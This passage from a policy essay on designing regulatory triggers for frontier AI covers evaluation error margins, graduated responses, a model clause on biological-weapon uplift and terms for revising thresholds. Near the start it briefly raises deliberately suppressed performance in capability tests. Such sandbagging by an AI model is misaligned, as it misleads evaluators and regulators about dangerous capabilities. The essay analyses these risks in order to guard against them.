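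An interval covers only some of the possible errors. METR's interval gives little information about whether the tasks resemble dangerous work, or whether the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. A developer that held back its model's performance could produce a precise but misleadingly low result and be rewarded for the precision. The drafter needs something like the recovery factor to allow for these errors, but nobody has the data to simulate them as Wade did, so any number would be a judgement. The drafter may also need to allow for growth between tests. If horizons doubled every four months and evaluators tested every four months, the threshold would have to be half the dangerous level to guarantee a warning in time.

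These allowances multiply. A drafter who halved the 16-hour threshold and also used the upper end of an interval as wide as Sol's would catch models at about 2.3 hours. That may be acceptable for a duty to report but hard to defend for a halt. It is better to state each allowance separately, so that people can see and debate how much caution each one adds.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is less exact. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They must consider how the model might improve after the assessment, how the assessment might have understated its abilities, and how safeguards might fail. These are good reasons for a margin, but the code doesn't set its size, so a developer under commercial pressure could comply with a small one. Anthropic's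 first policy set a sixfold buffer, but its evaluators had no way to measure it. A margin based on the reported interval avoids both problems, at least for the error that the interval covers.

### Scaling the response

The drafter can best limit the harm from a poor test by dividing the response into steps of increasing severity. The regulator can then act in a small way on weak evidence and learn more before it does anything drastic. A single severe response would force it to choose between doing nothing and doing great damage on uncertain evidence.

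| What the evidence shows | Response | What a harmless model's developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer exceeds the compute and size thresholds | Register, test and report | Staff time |
| Quick tests no longer rule the capability out | Give an outside evaluator full access | Staff time and perhaps a few weeks |
| Outside testing still cannot rule it out | Secure the weights and block dangerous requests | The cost of safeguards and some frustrated customers |
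| The capability is likely and the safeguards fail | Restrict or halt use | Revenue and its position in the market |

The last step depends on the safeguards as well as the capability. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm of 50, and safeguards that cost 1 would prevent four-fifths of it. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it with safeguards costs 1 + 10p on average. That is at most 11, so a halt that costs 20 is worse even if the model is certainly dangerous. If the safeguards do not work, a halt is better than release once p exceeds 40 percent. With harm of 500, a halt is better than working safeguards when p is above 19 percent, and better than useless ones when p is above 4 percent. These numbers are again invented, but judging from them, a capability finding alone is rarely enough to justify a halt unless the possible harm is enormous.

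In February 2026 Anthropic promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning policies that become stricter as risk increases. In July, Anthropic (2026) recorded in the update log of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that the *Advanced AI Framework* fulfilled this goal. The framework has most of the parts of a ladder. Developers would publish a safety framework, release test results with each major model, report serious incidents within 15 days, and publish an assessment of their overall risks at least every six months. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. They would also have to maintain a security program that matches the damage a theft could do.

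But most of these duties would apply to every covered developer at once, whatever its models could do. The steps come mainly in enforcement. An agency could fine a developer that released a model with inadequate safeguards, forbid it to release more models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. One ground for doing so would be a finding that the models pose a significant catastrophic risk even with their safeguards, which is close to the condition the calculation supports. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests policymakers could start with a lighter version.

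TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the timing of the proposal as deliberate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and suing the Pentagon for blacklisting it, while Congress was negotiating over state AI laws. The company's interests are a reason to check which of its rivals the thresholds would cover.

Anthropic's company policy comes closer to a graduated system, recommending stronger protection for model weights as capabilities become more dangerous. If a model can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons, the policy recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft of the weights. If it can help well-resourced teams develop new kinds, even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to steal the weights. If it can automate AI research, the protection should also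 hold against malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic suggests that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter duties might be sensible for automated research. A legislator could use these recommendations as a starting point.

A graduated response also has weaknesses. A developer could stay on a low step by prolonging the testing, so each step needs a deadline and a default. For instance, if the outside evaluator lacks the access it needs by a certain date, the developer should have to apply the next step's safeguards. More steps also mean more thresholds to dispute. And a new model might be so much more capable than the last that it belongs on the top step before the regulator has finished with the first, so the regulator should be able to skip steps when the evidence is strong.

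A trigger that applies only at release is also too late for some dangers. California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but a company can use a model internally for months before that, and the Hugging Face breach involved a model nobody outside OpenAI could use. The law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A binding trigger should also require security measures and outside testing before extensive internal use begins.

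The power to halt needs the tightest limits. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency could obtain a temporary emergency order that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would let the government act within days on uncertain evidence without giving it open-ended power over a company's products. The framework also suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers in high-stakes cases, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one.

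### A model clause

The clause below covers help with biological weapons because developers have the most experience with safeguards in this area and researchers have tried to measure the effect directly. It uses a rule-out standard for safeguards that developers have already shown they can afford, and a rule-in standard for suspension. Laboratory trials take months, so the clause allows release with safeguards while a trial is under way. The thresholds for coverage come from Anthropic's framework. The other numbers are illustrative, and a legislature would have to set its own.

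1. This section applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The regulator may add another developer if a scientific panel gives written reasons to believe that its model has the capability in paragraph 2.
2. A model has the capability if its help would at least double the chance that a person with a college education, but no specialist training, could produce a biological weapon able to cause mass casualties.
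3. Before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company, the developer must give an evaluator chosen by the regulator full access to it, including a version without safety filters or training to refuse requests.
4. The regulator must treat the model as having the capability unless the evaluator reports one of the following:
   - The model failed a screening test that any model with the capability would pass.
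   - In a trial on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the model's effect was below a doubling of the success rate.
5. While the regulator treats a model as having the capability, the developer may release or use it only with safeguards that reliably prevent users from obtaining such help, and with security that makes theft of the weights by a criminal or terrorist group very unlikely.
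6. If the evaluator finds that the model probably has the capability and that the safeguards do not meet paragraph 5, the regulator may suspend its release and use for up to 60 days. Only a court may extend the suspension.
7. The regulator must publish its reasons for every decision under paragraphs 4 and 6, and may withhold only details that would help someone make a weapon, weaken security or reveal a trade secret.
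8. This section expires three years after it takes effect unless the legislature renews it.

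## Revising a trigger without emptying it

The model clause expires after three years and provides no other way to correct it. If a laboratory trial in the first year showed that the clause covered the wrong models, the regulator would have to keep enforcing it or persuade the legislature to amend it. Developers could adjust the rule faster, but a rule they can change at will does not bind them, and they would be most tempted to change it just before it burdened them.

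Correcting a trigger is often hard to distinguish from evading it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on 31 March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave plausible reasons for both changes, but a company that only wanted an easier rule could have given the same reasons. A drafter should therefore settle in advance who may change the rule, when, and on what evidence.

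### Terms for revision

Fixed review dates mean that nobody has to win an argument about whether to reopen the rule. Reviews should be frequent enough to keep up with the technology, which for AI probably means at least once a year. Each review also needs new evidence, or the parties will repeat their old arguments. The rule should therefore say what evidence is missing, who must collect it and who pays.

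Someone other than the developer should make the revision and publish the reasons. The procedure can also be stricter for loosening the rule than for tightening it. In the earlier worked example, a miss was 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, so a mistaken loosening would usually do more damage than a mistaken tightening. One objection is that errors on the strict side will accumulate if tightening is easier than loosening. A drafter can limit this by making any quick tightening lapse after a year unless it passes the full procedure.

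Another possible term forbids loosening the trigger while a model is near the threshold, because the pressure to loosen it is greatest then. But the regulator might then never get a chance to correct a real mistake. If "near" means above a quarter of the threshold, and models' scores double every four months, the leading models would spend eight months in that range and then cross the threshold. It would be more practical to let the regulator loosen the trigger at any time, but only for models whose training starts after the decision. The US Constitution similarly delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election.

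These terms have to cover changes to the test as well as changes to the threshold. METR's revision of its task suite in January raised some models' scores and lowered others'. A regulator with a three-hour threshold would have had to raise it to about 4.7 hours to keep it equally strict for GPT-5, but lower it to about 1.3 hours to keep it equally strict for one version of GPT-4. No single conversion works for both, so before replacing a test, the regulator should run the old and new versions on the same models and publish which models would gain or lose an exemption.

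Changes to definitions raise the same problem. Anthropic described its April 2026 changes as "mostly clarificatory", although defining its research threshold by capabilities rather than productivity made the threshold much harder to meet. Whoever benefits from such a change should not decide whether it is only a clarification.

Finally, the rule needs a default in case nobody does the review. The default should not reward whoever caused the delay. If a developer withholds data, the safeguards should stay in place. The rule should not lapse when the regulator is late, because a hostile administration could then end it by doing nothing.

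### Article 5.7 and Japan's fruit tests

International trade law has a model for rules of this kind. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, a country that restricts imports to protect human, animal or plant health normally needs sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure without it, on four conditions, which UNCTAD's *Dispute Settlement*, a United Nations training course, treats one by one:

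1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The government seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government must meet all four. It can therefore act on limited evidence, but it cannot keep the measure indefinitely without trying to improve that evidence.

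Japan lost a WTO case on this point. It banned American walnuts and several American fruits that might carry the codling moth, unless exporters could show that a treatment such as fumigation killed the pest. The dispute in the WTO's *Japan* appeal report was over making exporters prove the treatment again for each variety of a product, even from one kind of apple to the next. Each variety took at least two years to test, according to American trade officials quoted in The Japan Times' *WTO sides with U.S. in apple trade dispute* (1998).

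In February 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected Japan's argument that Article 5.7 protected the requirement. Japan had not looked for evidence on whether differences between varieties affected the treatment, or reviewed the requirement in the four years since the agreement took effect. The Appellate Body held that a reasonable period for review depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to get, and that in this case the information would have been fairly easy to collect.

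An AI trigger could adopt the same conditions, with some changes. "A reasonable period" is too vague when models change every few months, so the rule should set a review date. Article 5.7 also guards mainly against excessive caution, and it relies on exporting countries to complain. Developers would readily complain about a trigger that is too strict, but someone else would need the right to complain about one that is too loose.

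It is also uncertain what should happen when a government fails in its duties. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, raises the case of a state that legitimately adopts a provisional measure and then refuses to do the required research. If the measure becomes unlawful, people lose protection because their government was negligent. If it survives, the duty to do research means little. A drafter can avoid this problem by letting a court order the research while the safeguards stay in force.

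### How rarely agencies plan to revise their rules

American presidents of both parties, including Jimmy Carter in 1978 and Ronald Reagan in 1981, have told federal agencies to review their old rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined what came of such plans, collecting 32 federal initiatives, mostly on the environment, health and safety. They counted an initiative as "planned adaptation" only if it had a prior commitment to reconsider a rule and a systematic way of gathering new evidence for that purpose.

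Only five of the 32 initiatives qualified, covering air quality, aircraft safety, the monitoring of approved drugs, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. More than half failed a more basic check, because the researchers could not confirm that agencies had carried them out or that they dealt with the substance of the rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Other initiatives collected evidence or changed rules, but not both. For example, the highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

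Five out of 32 is not an estimate of how often regulators in general plan to revise their rules, because the researchers found their cases by asking lawyers and officials and by reading an earlier survey, and they thought more examples might exist. But they were looking for programs that already claimed to revise rules, so the low number suggests that a promise of review is worth little by itself.

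Even the strongest program, the Environmental Protection Agency's five-year reviews of air quality limits, has often missed its deadlines. The agency began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. But it did complete reviews for all six pollutants, relaxing some limits and tightening others. A drafter who wants reviews to happen should therefore let outsiders sue when one is overdue.

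The air program also supports the argument that a rule in force creates demand for evidence. Congress gave the agency more money for research on particles, and scientists planned a ten-year program around the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that people have little reason to pay for research that might overturn a decision they regard as permanent. They infer this from a few cases and don't compare them with similar rules that had no review date, but it is a sensible explanation of what happened.

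All five programs kept the people who assessed the evidence separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on some DC-10s and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House had resisted the board's advice. The board cannot impose its recommendations, but the authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of them. For an AI trigger, an independent evaluator could similarly report on the test, and a regulator could decide on the threshold.

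Reviews also need steady funding. The panel that sets human nutrition standards used to review them about every five years. It lost its core funding in 1995 and now has to find sponsors for each review.

The agencies had understandable reasons to dislike revision. Some officials said they could hardly afford to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. It can also seem unfair to enforce a rule that may soon change. The researchers speculate that firms prefer a stable bad rule to one that keeps changing, and that public-interest groups fear being outspent if they have to contest the same rule repeatedly. The fear of being outspent applies strongly to AI, because the largest developers have far more money than their critics.

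### Revision powers in current AI law

The EU has given its regulator more power to revise a threshold than the American states have given theirs. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the technology, for example when algorithms become more efficient. It can do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The threshold is still at its original level, so the Commission has apparently not used this power. The article sets no deadline for a decision, and the Commission can raise or lower the threshold by the same procedure.

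Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers. The definitions won't change unless the legislature acts, so this could easily become another case in which officials learn that a trigger needs updating but the trigger stays the same.

New York wrote its thresholds into the RAISE Act too. Legislators have already revised the act, replacing its spending test with a revenue test before it took effect. But they did so in a negotiation with the governor, not after a scheduled review of evidence. It is less clear whether the state's new oversight office must review the definitions regularly, as California's department must.

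| Rule | Who can change it | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5.7 measure | The importing government | Within a reasonable period | Another country can bring a dispute |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary | The threshold stays |
| SB 53 definitions | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Any time | The definitions stay |
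| Anthropic's policy | Its board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Any time | The policy stays |

Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. In April, for example, the company gave the trust the right to request an outside review. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose every change, and nobody outside the company's governance has to approve it.

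### When competitors lack safeguards

Company policies often contain a revision term that lets a developer relax its safeguards if its rivals have weaker ones. The reasoning is that a careful company's restraint may not benefit the public if a careless one releases an equally dangerous model anyway.

The escape clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy was of this kind. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government if it used the clause. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards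 more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's conditions amount to a promise to provide evidence and publish its reasons. But both clauses fail to meet two of the terms above. The developer decides whether the clause applies, although it may know little about its rival's safeguards. The clause is also most likely to apply when the developer's own models are near the threshold, because frontier companies tend to reach similar capabilities at about the same time.

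Anthropic's policy used to start with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if others fell short. The current version starts with more modest ones. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match their protections and delay development and deployment until it does. If a single competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

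When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the old clause left the strong safeguards in place, at least on paper, but the new one leaves them out. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies. The new clause can help preserve high standards, but it does little to create them. Suppose two companies both adopted it. If both already had strong safeguards, it would require them to keep those safeguards, but if both had weak ones, it would not require either company to strengthen them first.

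The policy does have a stricter procedure for one related decision. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and wants to continue partly because its contribution to that risk is small, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. This is better than leaving the decision to executives, but the decision still stays within the company.

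A competitor clause is much less necessary when a binding trigger covers every domestic developer, though foreign developers may still be a reason to include one. In that case, the regulator should decide whether to relax a safeguard, using evidence it can check. For instance, blocking dangerous requests to a domestic model may protect very little if someone has already published the weights of an equally capable model, and anyone can test the published model to confirm what it can do. A claim about a rival's unreleased system is much harder to verify. Any relaxation should cover only the safeguard that has become pointless, and should end when the facts that justified it change.

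### Rigid commitments and broken promises

Karnofsky argues that people often underestimate the harm a rule can do when it is hard to revise. If its drafters misjudged the future, a rigid commitment can force a company to do something that no longer helps. Employees who consider a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and others may turn against safety work in general. He therefore wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is wrong. He thinks it should be hard to drop a good policy for a bad reason, but not hard to revise policies in general.

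He also disputes that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year of effort. He did not want the company to wait until the old rule was about to require a pause, because a last-minute change would have suggested to other developers that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

Critics reply that people had relied on the old policy as a promise. One recalls that Anthropic employees told him to hold the company to its thresholds, and that one employee publicly accused a sceptic of not having read the policy. He also says that when he warned people that China would steal the weights of powerful models, some answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If his account is right, the promise affected what people believed about the danger, and a later revision could not undo that.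 He compares the company to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses its right to amend its privacy policy so that it can share them.

The two sides disagree less about the change itself than this suggests. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its commitments just because it had made them, even if that led to a senseless pause. But he thinks a company must still answer for breaking a promise, and for having made one it was sure to break.

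Karnofsky is right that drafters will make mistakes and that someone must be able to correct them. But his account of a year's work doesn't answer the critics, because the obstacles were inside the company, where outsiders could not see or rely on them. The critics' complaint would have been weaker if the 2023 policy had prominently stated which parts could change and what had to happen first. People could then have relied on the revision procedure even as the safeguards changed. A statute with good revision terms would give them such a procedure, and the developer could not rewrite it.

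### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces the legislature to review a rule, but the rule can lapse while it is still needed. In July 2023, the federal security program for high-risk chemical plants lapsed because the Senate had not renewed it, although the House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension. A developer that dislikes an AI trigger could end it just by delaying the renewal vote, and might postpone expensive safeguards in the hope that the rule would soon lapse.

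A rule with an expiry date can also survive without being improved. Legislators may renew it without much review because letting it lapse looks irresponsible, or they may remove the date. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A poor AI test could survive the same way, especially once companies have built their compliance around it.

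In the earlier worked example, letting a useful trigger lapse does more harm than keeping an unnecessary one, provided the trigger requires only safeguards. Suppose developers release 40 models a year under the 60/30 trigger, with safeguards that cost 1 unit and avert 50 units of harm. If 5 percent of models are dangerous, letting the trigger lapse for a year causes a net loss of about 47 units. If only 0.5 percent are dangerous, keeping it for a year causes a net loss of about 6. A legislator who doesn't know which case is true should keep the trigger if the first has more than about an 11 percent chance. But if the trigger requires a halt that costs 20 units, it does more harm than good in both cases. The safeguards should therefore continue by default, and the power to halt should expire.

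The following paragraphs could replace the three-year expiry in paragraph 8 of the model clause. The periods are again illustrative. In the United States, the panel's members might have to be government officers for its recommendations to take effect automatically.

8. Every twelve months, an independent scientific panel must publish an assessment of the tests used under this section and recommend any changes. Covered developers must pay for at least one laboratory trial a year, which the panel designs and publishes.
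9. Within 90 days of each assessment, the regulator must decide whether to change the tests, the capability threshold or the required safeguards, and publish its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the panel's recommendations take effect.
10. The regulator may tighten these requirements between reviews if the panel finds new evidence of danger. The change lapses after a year unless the next review confirms it.
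11. The regulator may loosen a requirement only if the panel agrees in writing, and only for models whose training begins after the decision. Replacing a test counts as loosening if the new test would exempt a model that the old one covered.
12. If the panel does not publish its assessment on time, the existing safeguards remain in force, and any person may ask a court to order the assessment.
13. The power to suspend a model under paragraph 6 expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. The rest of this section continues until the legislature repeals it.
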